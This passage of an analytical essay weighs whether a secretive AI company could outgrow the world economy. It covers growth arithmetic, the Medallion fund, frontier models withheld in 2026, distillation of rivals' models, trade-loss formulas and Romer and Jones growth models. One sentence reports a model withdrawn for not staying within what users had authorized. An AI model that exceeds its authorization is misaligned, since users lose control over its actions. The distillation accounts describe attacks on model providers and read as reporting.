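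It would still need machines, buildings and robots for that labor to direct. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy half of it. It would have to use its capital to build more. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches

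$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the rest of the world has.

Davidson originally doubted that physical capital would double this fast, because he had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion. He also expected governments to intervene, since the company could turn that much industry into military power.

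He later added a note to the essay saying that he should have started from the AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. By then, the company would have much better AI to design its robots and would have had longer to experiment with them.

This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he told a reader of the essay that he would still bet against it. He thought the most likely versions involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that doubled in number every month at first and then faster. If the company had only six months, its capital would have to double every seventeen days on average to pass $400 trillion.

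## The case for buying inputs on the market while keeping the core technology secret

A company whose robots doubled every few weeks would need far more chips, metals and electricity than it could make itself, so it couldn't be self-sufficient. Under selective secrecy, it would trade freely for these ordinary inputs but withhold its most valuable technology. This is the strongest answer to Hanson, whose argument counts mainly against autarky.

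### Public and private knowledge

Let P be the stock of ideas that anyone can use, and S the stock that only the project knows. Then

project's knowledge = P + S

everyone else's knowledge = P

As in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, suppose that researchers make discoveries in proportion to the ideas they can use. Public knowledge grows at a rate g, and the project's own researchers would expand its knowledge at a rate a if they had no outside help. Each year the private stock gains a(P + S) and the public stock gains gP. The project's advantage, s = S/P, therefore changes at the rate

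ds/dt = a(1 + s) − gs

If a is smaller than g, the advantage settles at a/(g − a). The table compares this with full isolation when public knowledge grows by 5 percent a year.

| Project's research effort, relative to everyone else's | Growth of its knowledge in full isolation | Eventual advantage under selective secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% a year | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% a year | 11% |
| 50% | 2.5% a year | 100% |
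| 90% | 4.5% a year | 900% |
| 100% | 5% a year | no limit |

A project that does a tenth as much research as everyone else would soon fall behind in isolation. If it keeps its own results secret but still reads what others publish, it ends up knowing 11 percent more than they do and stays ahead. Its advantage grows without limit only if it does at least as much research as everyone else combined, and a project that large could keep up in isolation too.

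Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research could gain a decisive advantage. In the same model, such a company would eventually have 75 percent more ideas than anyone else. Public knowledge would take about eleven years to reach the company's present level at 5 percent growth, and less than seven months at 100 percent growth. However, the company's output wouldn't rise in proportion to its ideas, because it would still need machines and workers to use them.

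These results assume that nobody else keeps secrets, rediscovers the project's ideas or steals them, which favors the project. If other companies also stopped publishing, the project would have less research to learn from. Kokotajlo thought these companies would struggle to keep their secrets from the project. He argued that one corporation can keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but a coalition covering much of the economy would include people willing to leak or sell its secrets. A critic replied that companies already keep technology private and charge for its use, so the project would have to sell something to pay them.

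### Whether hoarding burns money faster than it extends a lead

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual but very fast progress was Kokotajlo's premise, thought a secretive project would fall behind because it would lose sales. In a comment on Kokotajlo's 2019 post, he wrote that people let others use their inventions because the payments help them invent more, so a project that declines the money will end up with fewer inventions than its ordinary competitors. If its inventions really made it far more productive than everyone else, he argued, it could get just as far by selling products.

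Kokotajlo answered that he thought investors could cover a leading project's losses for about five years. At the time, DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that this would work during such fast growth. If AI were transforming the economy, perhaps a tenth of world output would go into AI research, and even Google couldn't afford to compete without some short-term profit. Kokotajlo largely accepted the point. Investors who could afford the leading project one year would be far poorer the next than those whose companies had sold their technology. For example, if competitors' budgets double every year, a project with a fixed budget that starts out matching theirs will be spending an eighth as much after three years. It might still have knowledge they lack, but its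 lead would shrink along with its relative funding.

Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with everyone else's income. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, though he doubted that a company could.

Wei Dai pointed out that a company could also sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo described such a firm in his later debate with Davidson. It keeps its best AI for itself and sells access to its second-best, which is still much better than anything its competitors have. It also earns money from drugs, software, films and consulting. It spends the money on raw materials and labor to build self-replicating robots and factories, until it has enough of them that it no longer needs the money.

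The firm would still need inputs that only one supplier makes. Kokotajlo thought that if ASML charged too much for its chipmaking machines, the firm could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to sell to it instead and build its own machines within six months. Davidson replied that ASML's factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so even a far more efficient newcomer would lose months of its lead copying them.

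Secrecy has disadvantages besides lost sales. Researchers often share unfinished work with people who share theirs, so a project that only reads published papers will learn of many results late. Scientists who want to build a reputation by publishing may prefer to work elsewhere. A project must also show or sell something to gain a reputation as the leader, which attracts talent and investment, or to collect data from a growing number of users. Kokotajlo lists both among the things that lengthen a lead.

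### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, an investment company on Long Island, has traded on open markets for more than three decades while keeping its methods secret. Its founder, the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, hired scientists to find patterns in prices and refused to explain how the company made its money. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that its main fund, Medallion, returned almost 40 percent a year after fees from 1988 through 2023.

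Renaissance depended heavily on outside inputs. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* describes its powerful computers, its heavy spending on data and its recruitment of a group from IBM that had worked on speech recognition and machine translation. Two of them, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, came for a 50 percent raise and later ran the company. The scientists could not publish their trading methods, but inside the company they met every week to discuss ideas, and anyone could work on any part of the system. Few left for anything other than academia or philanthropy. When two researchers joined a competitor in 2003, Renaissance sued them, fearing they would take its secrets with them, and the parties later settled.

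Other funds still found some of the same patterns. In August 2007, losses forced several large funds with similar methods to sell their holdings, and Medallion lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, within days. Simons told investors in another Renaissance fund that competitors undoubtedly shared some of its signals. Medallion recovered and finished the year up 85.9 percent.

However good its methods were, Medallion could not grow without limit, because it could earn only what it won from the people it traded with. At 40 percent a year, $10 billion would become more than $8 trillion in twenty years. But Simons concluded early on that too much money would ruin the returns, since a large fund's own trades move prices against it. The company stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993, removed them altogether in 2005, and kept the fund at around $10 billion by regularly paying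 out the profits.

Like Kokotajlo's imagined firm, Renaissance also sold outsiders a less valuable product, in its case access to three public funds. By 2016 those funds held about $26 billion, more than twice as much as Medallion. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent, while one of the public funds lost more than 33 percent, according to Institutional Investor.

Medallion is an exceptional success, so we can't infer from it how often secrecy succeeds. Its secrets were also unusually easy to protect, because a buyer of shares learns very little about why the seller is selling. An AI company reveals more, because its customers see its product at work every time they use it.

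### AI models withheld from the public

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sell access to many of their models. In 2026 they also withheld some models or offered them only to selected customers, mostly for safety reasons or because the government told them to.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers because it was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In June it took down two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days after unveiling them, because the United States government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. OpenAI objected to making such approval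 a long-term practice and hoped for a wider release within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

OpenAI later sold GPT-6 Cyber only to security teams it had vetted. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra that specializes in finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers used it to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux operating system, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also scrapped a general model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized. It released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

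Much of what the developers did fits these reasons better than it fits hoarding. OpenAI gave software maintainers details of 304 critical flaws and proposed fixes. It also briefly paused training of its most capable models, which would be odd for a company trying to extend a secret lead. In October it published mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released.

The companies may nevertheless be building up a large private stock of technology. In November, Mills (2026) reported on the two companies' internal worries in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to stop training new ones. The unreleased models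 are reportedly far more capable than the public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). Because these accounts come from anonymous employees, they do not reliably measure the gap in capability.

A company that uses a withheld model for its own research gains the same advantage whether it withheld the model for safety or to get ahead. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may delay releases even at a commercial cost. Some employees fear that executives will put profits first. Doing so would lead the companies to release more, consistent with Christiano's argument about lost revenue.

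### Copying through a model's outputs

Others begin to copy whatever a developer releases. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Outsiders can measure only the models they can test, so the lag behind unreleased models is probably longer.

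A four-month lead is fairly small, even for a company that does a large share of the research. If a company does 30 percent of all research, knowledge doubles every year, and each of the company's secrets becomes public after four months, its private stock consists only of what it discovered in the last four months. That gives it about 7 percent more ideas than everyone else, compared with 75 percent if nothing leaked. If knowledge doubled every fifteen years instead, its advantage would be about half a percent.

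Competitors catch up partly through their own research and partly through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distilling a competitor's model can yield powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

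Anthropic's later accusations covered at least seven companies and were much larger in scale. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The NSA, CISA and FBI reached a similar view in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and saying it significantly shortened their development times. The accusers have commercial or national interests at stake. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, has denied developing its models this way, and Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

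Distillation also has limits. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that the practice is widespread but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A copier gets only selected skills, and only from a model it can query. If a developer uses its best model internally for two months before releasing it, and competitors then need four months to copy it, the developer has a six-month lead over them. It loses sales during the first two months, and competitors may still make the same discoveries independently.

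Better defenses might let a developer sell its models while making them harder to copy. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that copiers collected 90 to 99 percent less data because of its new safeguards. But copiers can turn to another seller. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly switched to copying GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defenses, though International Business Times' *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. When several companies sell models of similar quality, one company's precautions protect mainly the abilities that its competitors' models lack.

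Hanson's position depends on whether rapid progress will still need discoveries and specialized inputs from a very large number of people. The case for a runaway leader depends on whether its AIs could do most of the research and build industry faster than others could copy it. Selective secrecy works only if a project can keep earning enough to buy its inputs without competitors learning its secrets from its products.

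## What an economy loses by closing, at once and over time

A project that can't earn enough to buy its inputs has to make them itself or go without. Economists estimate that a large country would probably lose only a few percent of its income by closing its borders if its technology stayed the same. Estimates that also count the loss of foreign ideas are much larger, but they rest on assumptions that are harder to check.

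### A formula for the immediate loss

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in several widely used trade models, two numbers are enough to calculate the loss from autarky. The first, D, is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own goods. The second, e, is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers turn away from foreign goods when those goods become more expensive. If e is 5, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of foreign goods reduces spending on them by about 5 percent relative to spending on home goods.

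Americans spend about 92 percent of their money on American goods and 8 percent on foreign ones. If foreign goods become 1 percent more expensive, the cost of living rises by 8 percent of 1 percent, or 0.08 percent. Buyers also switch to American goods, whose share of spending rises from 92 percent to about 92.37 percent, a relative increase of 0.4 percent. Dividing that increase by the elasticity of 5 also gives 0.08 percent.

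The same relationship holds at every further step. Each time the home share rises by 1 percent, real income falls by 1/e percent. Closing the border means repeating these steps until the home share reaches 100 percent, and adding them all up gives

loss from autarky = 1 − D^(1/e)

For the United States, D is 0.92, so the loss is about 1.7 percent of income if e is 5. If e is 1, meaning foreign goods are much harder to replace, the loss is 8 percent.

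| Share of spending on own goods | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 5 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 24% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 60% | 37% |

Small countries usually lose more from closing because they spend a larger share of their money on imports. Belgium spends over 30 percent, and Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put its loss at 7.7 percent.

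The home share comes from trade statistics, but economists must estimate the elasticity. They usually compare how much countries buy from one another when tariffs or shipping costs differ, and the median estimate is about 5. These comparisons mostly show how easily buyers switch from one foreign supplier to another, such as from a German carmaker to a Japanese one. A country that closes its borders has to replace all its foreign suppliers with domestic ones, which is probably harder. The formula also assumes that the elasticity is constant, although the last imports a country gives up may be the hardest to replace.

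### Why the formula fails for a very small unit

A firm or laboratory makes only a tiny part of what it uses. If it makes 1 percent and e is 5, the formula gives a loss of about 60 percent. Even a loss that large would not rule out outgrowing the world economy, because a one-time loss of output would only delay it.

But the 60 percent figure comes from applying the formula well beyond the cases it was meant for. The elasticity comes from countries that already have farms, power stations and factories, and can expand them when imports stop. A laboratory that makes 1 percent of what it uses has almost nothing to expand. The simple formula also treats everything the laboratory buys as a single good, as if it could make up for a shortage of electricity by using more of something else. An isolated laboratory would probably lose far more than 60 percent at first, and might be unable to operate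 at all.

The laboratory's losses would shrink over time if it survived long enough to adapt. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare point out that the losses from a sudden closure are largest at the beginning, because workers and equipment take time to move into new industries. A project that stockpiled inputs and built its own suppliers before closing would lose less, but it would need to trade with the world while it prepared.

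### Goods that a country cannot replace

Even for a large country, the total share of imports can hide dependence on a few goods. Imagine an economy that spends 90 percent of its money on goods it makes entirely at home and 10 percent on computer chips, a fifth of which it makes itself. It spends 92 percent of its money on its own goods, just as the United States does. Suppose also that it always spends a tenth of its income on chips, however expensive they become. Its loss from autarky is then

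1 − (home share of chips)^(0.1/e)

With an elasticity of 5, the loss is 3.2 percent, about twice what the simple formula gives. If foreign chips are hard to replace and the elasticity is 1, the loss is 15 percent. If the economy also makes just one in a thousand of the chips it uses, it loses half its income, even though chips are only a tenth of its spending. As the home share of chips approaches zero, the loss approaches 100 percent.

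Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's *Trade Theory with Numbers* (2013) applies this kind of calculation to 40 countries, using data on 35 industries. It then adds intermediate goods, the parts and materials that firms buy to make other things. When imported steel becomes more expensive, so do domestic machines and everything made with them. In the final version, expensive inputs also discourage new firms from starting, so buyers have fewer products to choose from.

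| What the model includes | Loss for the United States | Average loss across 40 countries |
|---|---|---|
| One industry | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Several industries | 4.4% | 15.3% |
| Intermediate goods as well | 8% | 27.1% |
| Fewer new firms as well | 8.6% | 32.3% |

All four rows describe the same world with the same trade, so the differences come from the models. Part of the jump between the first two rows comes from assuming that people spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's goods, when in practice they would give up some goods if the price rose high enough. The estimate in the last row is even more fragile. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare used each industry's actual purchases in that version, the losses became too large for the model to calculate, so they had to use simplified figures.

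The models also leave out natural resources, which matter a great deal to a country without its own oil or metals. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite Fally and Sayre, who found that accounting for these resources can make the estimated loss much larger, though not for the United States, which has plenty of both.

An AI project is more like the chip example than like the United States. It can't train a large model without chips, whereas people can drink less coffee if it becomes expensive. So the share of a project's budget that goes to outside suppliers may be a poor measure of how much it depends on them.

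### Three closures that economists have measured

Few countries have moved between autarky and open trade quickly enough for anyone to measure the difference. Japan did so in the 1850s, when Western powers forced it to open its ports after more than 200 years of near-isolation. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

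One estimate of Japan's gain from opening to trade uses the goods it bought and sold abroad between 1868 and 1875, with the quantities reduced slightly to allow for economic growth. At prices from before the opening, the imports were worth about 0.22 gold ryō (the Japanese currency of the time) more per person than the exports. This is the most that Japan could have gained. It would have gained less if silk and tea became more expensive to produce as more workers moved into those industries.

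No national accounts exist for Japan in the early 1850s, so Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate its income from a study of one region in the 1840s and from national figures for about 1880. Their estimates of the gain from trade ranged from 5.4 to 9.1 percent of GDP, depending on the method, and they concluded that it was at most 8 or 9 percent.

Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woolen cloth and muskets, which made up only about a fifth of imports. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had hardly improved in two centuries. The finding fits the models with several industries, in which a few hard-to-replace goods account for much of the loss. It is also one of the less certain parts of the estimate, because Bernhofen and Brown had to infer what these goods were worth in a closed Japan from the high prices that Dutch traders charged for small quantities.

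An earlier study by the economist J. Richard Huber estimated Japan's gain at up to 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown objected that Huber had measured the wages of city workers instead of national income, and that his comparison ran into the late 1870s, when Western technology was arriving. They deliberately chose years before Japan imported much machinery, so their figure excludes the value of that technology. While Japan was closed, new inventions had cut the price of cotton cloth by three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840, but Japanese workers were still spinning and weaving by hand. The 8 or 9 percent includes the benefit of buying the cheaper cloth, but not the benefit of learning to make it.

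In December 1807, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to stop the British and French navies from seizing them. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, found that domestic prices of the main exports fell by about 27 percent because farmers could no longer ship their cotton and flour abroad, while import prices rose by about a third.

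Irwin first valued the trade of 1807 at prices during the embargo and found that losing it would have cost $47 million. He then adjusted for consumers buying different goods, producers switching to making goods that had been imported, and the trade that continued. His final estimate of the cost was about 5 percent of national income, of which exports and shipping then earned about 13 percent.

The result depends on how one makes these allowances. A draft Irwin circulated in 2001 put the cost at 8 percent. It is unclear, for instance, how much American manufacturers expanded. Writers at the time praised the growth of workshops in Philadelphia, but an index of industrial output shows almost no change in the industries that competed with imports. The index leaves out blacksmiths, households and other small producers, who may have increased their output.

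Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, used the formula instead to estimate the embargo's cost. He estimated from trade between 1792 and 1807 that Americans switched between home and foreign goods less readily than most modern estimates suggest, with an e of about 2.6. The home share of spending rose from 83 to 91 percent during the embargo, which gives a loss of 3.6 percent, or 4.3 percent after he allowed for tariffs and unbalanced trade. The uncertainty range is 2.8 to 8.1 percent. With the same e, stopping the remaining imports would have raised the total loss to about 7 percent.

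Two different methods therefore give similar estimates of the embargo's losses, which supports using the formula for a large country that can feed itself. But the embargo lasted only fourteen months, which was too short for new factories to make up for the missing goods or for Americans to fall behind in technology.

Etkes and Zimring (2015), in *When Trade Stops*, used household and firm surveys to study the blockade of Gaza that Israel tightened in 2007. They estimated that it had lowered Gazans' welfare by 14 to 27 percent on average by 2010. A war in the winter of 2008–09 also damaged the economy, which makes the blockade's effect harder to isolate. Still, the loss was several times as large as in Japan or the United States, as one would expect for a much smaller territory that depended far more on outside suppliers.

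Losses like those in Japan and the United States would only slightly delay a large country or bloc in outgrowing the world economy. So the skeptics' case against isolating such an economy has to rest mainly on how isolation affects its growth, and therefore on ideas.

### How much growth comes from foreign research

The flow of ideas between countries is harder to measure than imports because nobody records when an engineer reads a foreign patent. In *International Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) inferred this flow among five leading research economies: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They reasoned that inventors pay for patents in the countries where they expect others to use their ideas, and fitted a model to data on patents, research and productivity.

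Keller reports an estimate that research done abroad accounted for 87 percent of productivity growth in France. The United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five countries studied. These estimates depend on the model used, because the data do not show directly which idea made which factory more productive.

Suppose French productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and French research accounts for 13 percent of this growth. If France lost all foreign ideas and its own research continued as before, productivity would grow by only about 0.26 percent a year. It would be about 16 percent lower than in an open France after ten years, and about 58 percent lower after fifty. Within ten years, closing the border to ideas would thus cost more than the loss of trade in goods did under the embargo or Japan's isolation.

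The real loss could be smaller, because French researchers would rediscover some of what they could no longer read and the government might pay for more research. It could also be larger, because researchers would have fewer ideas to build on and their own work might slow down. The calculation is also of little use for a leading country that makes most of the important discoveries itself.

Keller organizes his survey around a model that draws on Eaton and Kortum, in which ideas reach each country after a delay. A country with longer delays is less productive, but in the long run it grows as fast as the others because it keeps receiving ideas from abroad. Only a country that received no outside ideas would have to rely on its own research for all its growth. A project that learned of outside discoveries a year late would therefore be much better off than one that never learned of them.

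Coe and Helpman (1995), in *International R&D Spillovers*, tested whether trade carries these ideas, using data from 21 rich countries and Israel between 1971 and 1990. For each country, they added up the research of its trading partners, giving more weight to those it imported more from. Countries whose suppliers did more research tended to be more productive. They estimated that about a quarter of the benefit of research in the seven largest industrial economies went to their trading partners.

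Keller challenged this result in 1998. He replaced each country's real trading partners with randomly chosen ones and found spillovers that were just as large. If a country benefits equally from the research of countries it buys little from, the correlation can't show that ideas spread through imports. Coe and Hoffmaister replied that Keller's random weights were nearly equal, so he had shown that a simple average of foreign research also predicts productivity. Their reply answers part of the objection but doesn't establish how ideas spread between countries.

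The answer matters for a project that closes only some of the four flows. A project that stops buying foreign goods also loses much of the benefit of foreign research if ideas arrive mainly inside machines, but it could keep most of that benefit if they arrive through papers, conferences and newly hired experts. Keller's survey finds evidence that imports are a significant channel, but weaker evidence that companies learn by exporting. He adds that a country has to invest in its own skills and research to make use of foreign technology.

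### Models that add ideas to trade

Many economists suspect that the gains from trade are much larger than the simple formula suggests, because trade also affects innovation. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare are cautious about this, pointing out that the formula already covers some models in which firms invent new products. Trade brings an extra gain only if it makes inventing cheaper relative to producing, and the evidence on that is thin and contradictory. One study found that competition from Chinese imports made European firms more innovative, while another found that it made American firms less so.

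Trade can slow a country's growth in some models. If people learn by producing, a country that specializes in a mature industry may learn less than if it had spent a few years making computers, even poor ones. Governments have used this argument to protect young industries. By the same reasoning, an isolated economy could gain some skills it would otherwise have left to other countries, although it would have to do without those countries' products while it learned.

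Investment is a less controversial addition. Countries import much of their machinery, so cheaper trade lets them build up more of it. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite a study in which counting this effect made the gains from a 20 percent fall in trade costs 23 percent larger. An isolated project would lose this benefit, and the loss would matter more if the project planned to grow by building factories and robots.

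Models in which countries share ideas as well as goods give much larger figures. In an earlier model by Alvarez and Lucas, a country that produces 1 percent of world GDP gains 41 percent when it moves from autarky to trade without costs or barriers. *Trade, Diffusion and the Gains from Openness* (Rodríguez-Clare, 2007) also lets ideas spread between countries, with parameters chosen so that the model matches actual trade and growth. The total gain from openness for a country of the same size rises to between 206 and 240 percent.

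Economists measure the gains from being open relative to the closed economy's income, so the percentages are larger than the losses from closing, which are measured relative to the open economy's income. A country that gains 206 percent from being open has about three times its closed income and would lose 67 percent of its income by closing.

| What the country has | Gain over its closed income | Loss if it closes |
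|---|---|---|
| Free trade, in a model without shared ideas | 41% | 29% |
| Both trade and shared ideas | 206% to 240% | 67% to 71% |

In Rodríguez-Clare's model, trade alone accounts for a gain of 13 to 24 percent. This is less than in the model without shared ideas because trade and ideas can partly replace each other. A country that can import a good machine has less need to know how to make one, and vice versa. Losing both at once is therefore especially costly. This supports the view that a project loses less by ending trade if it keeps reading outside research.

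The 206 percent gain, however, comes from a model, not from observation, and depends on assumptions about how ideas spread and how quickly. The Japanese estimate of 8 percent rests on actual prices and cargoes, but leaves out most of what Japan later learned. The two figures also describe different countries, periods and kinds of trade, so the difference between them does not measure how much more ideas are worth than goods.

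*The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2020) models how trade might spread knowledge. In the model, people come up with new methods by combining their own ideas with insights from others, including the foreign producers who sell in their market. Buyers therefore learn from a more productive country's imports as well as saving money on them. The size of this learning gain depends on how much new methods rely on other people's insights relative to the inventor's own originality. If inventors needed hardly any outside insights, closing the border would do little harm beyond the immediate loss. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would be an extreme case of such an inventor.

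After the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in the late 1980s, workers in both countries changed jobs more often as firms started exporting or lost business to foreign competitors. *A Global View of Creative Destruction* (Hsieh, Klenow and Nath, 2019) matches this pattern with a model in which a firm takes over a market by improving on the product already sold there, so foreign competition spreads technology faster. The gains from freer trade in this model are about ten times as large as in a standard model with fixed technology. That difference is a model result, and it depends on firms being able to build on the foreign products they compete with.

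### Splitting the world into blocs

A leader in AI would be more likely to cut ties with its rivals than with everyone. The formula also covers this partial closure, often called decoupling. If the United States halved the share of its spending that goes to imports, from 8 to 4 percent, its income would fall by

1 − (0.92/0.96)^(1/5)

or about 0.8 percent, half the cost of complete autarky. As before, the cost would rise sharply if the lost imports included chips or other goods that it could not replace.

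Losing access to foreign ideas could make decoupling much more expensive. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, simulated a split between a Western and an Eastern bloc, using a model in which firms learn from their suppliers, much as in Buera and Oberfield's. The worst-hit regions lost more than a tenth of their income. Poorer regions lost the most because they could no longer learn from richer ones.

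These simulation results depend on how much firms really learn from their suppliers. But the uneven losses suggest that a bloc with most of the world's best researchers and suppliers might, by closing, slow other countries' growth more than its own.

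## Why more researchers and larger markets produce faster progress

A bloc that closes itself off will discover less than the whole world did together, even if it keeps most of the world's researchers. How much less depends on how the number of researchers and the number of customers for their inventions affect the pace of discovery. In one family of growth models, an isolated economy grows more slowly forever, while in another, which the evidence mostly favors, it falls behind by a certain amount and then grows as fast as the rest of the world.

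### What happens when two economies join

In the model from *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer divides an economy's skilled workers between manufacturing and research. Researchers invent designs for new kinds of machines. A patent stops anyone else from making a machine of that design, but other inventors can still read the patent and learn from it. An engineer today is therefore more productive than an equally educated engineer a century ago. If H is the number of skilled people in research, A the number of designs and d a constant, then

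new designs per year = d × H × A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of d × H. Twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate, permanently.

Romer then compares two identical economies, isolated from each other, with a single economy of the same total size. The combined economy grows more than twice as fast as either one alone. Growth in his model is proportional to the total number of skilled people minus a fixed amount, which is larger when people are less willing to save. Suppose each economy has 6 units of skilled people and the fixed amount is 2. The difference is 4 for each isolated economy and 10 for the combined one, which therefore grows 2.5 times as fast. An isolated economy with fewer than 2 units would do no research.

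After a merger, each new design can sell to twice as many customers, and each researcher can learn from twice as many designs. Rivera-Batiz and Romer separated these effects with the two models introduced earlier. In the model where trade in goods alone leaves growth unchanged, research needs only skilled people and earlier ideas. Opening trade doubles the market for each new machine, so inventing pays twice as much. But manufacturers can now buy twice as many kinds of machines, which also doubles what a skilled person can earn in manufacturing, so nobody moves into research.

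In the other model, research uses the same mix of labor and equipment as manufacturing, so a larger market makes each design more profitable without making it more expensive to invent. The exact cancellation in the first model depends on its particular equations. Romer found a similar cancellation in his own work and warned that slightly different equations would remove it.

Romer's best evidence for the effect of markets came from the historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who studied patents in the United States in the early nineteenth century. Counties with navigable waterways produced more patents than those without, and patenting rose sharply in counties next to a new canal. But canals also brought travelers and news, so some of the increase may have come from the spread of ideas rather than larger markets.

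The difference matters to a project that closes only some of the four flows. Customers speed up research by paying for it, so a government with enough money could take their place, but other people's discoveries would be much harder to replace.

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) found in *International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change* that new trade restrictions between similar regions, such as Europe and North America, reduce worldwide growth. If the regions are alike, both slow down and neither gains a lead.

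### When ideas get harder to find

Romer's model fits twentieth-century growth poorly. According to Charles Jones's survey *Growth and Ideas*, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. The growth rate should have risen about as much under Romer's equation. Yet American income per person has grown at close to 1.8 percent a year since 1870. Romer had acknowledged that steady growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. He made the assumption because he saw no sign in recent history that research was getting harder.

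Jones changed the equation to allow for this. Let S be the number of researchers, A the level of technology and g its growth rate. Then

g = a · S^b · A^(−c)

where a is a constant. The exponent b measures the returns to adding researchers. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent c measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b at 1 and c at 0, the equation is the same as Romer's.

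If c is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress as technology advances. Growth stays constant only if S^b rises as fast as A^c, which means that b times the growth rate of S must equal c times the growth rate of A. Therefore

long-run g = (b/c) × growth rate of S

With g constant, the original equation also gives the level of technology:

A = (a/g)^(1/c) · S^(b/c)

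So the number of researchers determines how advanced an economy is, while the growth in their number determines how fast it advances.

If an isolated unit has 1 percent of the world's researchers, and b is 1 and c is 3, its technology settles at 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 percent of the world's level. Its technology then grows as fast as the world's, provided that the unit adds researchers at the same percentage rate. The unit lags less in technology than in number of researchers because it is working on easier problems, which the rest of the world solved long ago.

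The table shows how far the unit falls behind if it starts at the world's level of technology, which grows by 2 percent a year. In Romer's model, the unit's growth drops to 0.02 percent a year. In Jones's model, the unit's technology after t years, as a fraction of the world's, is the cube root of 0.01 + 0.99e^(−0.06t).

| Years after isolation | Unit's technology in Romer's model | Unit's technology in Jones's model |
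|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% of the world's | 82% of the world's |
| 25 | 61% | 61% |
| 50 | 37% | 39% |
| 100 | 14% | 23% |
| 200 | 2% | 22% |

The two models give almost the same result for half a century. In Jones's model, too, isolation slows growth for decades, although the slowdown is temporary. Its eventual end would do little to help a small project that hoped to outgrow the world within a few years.

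### How large c is

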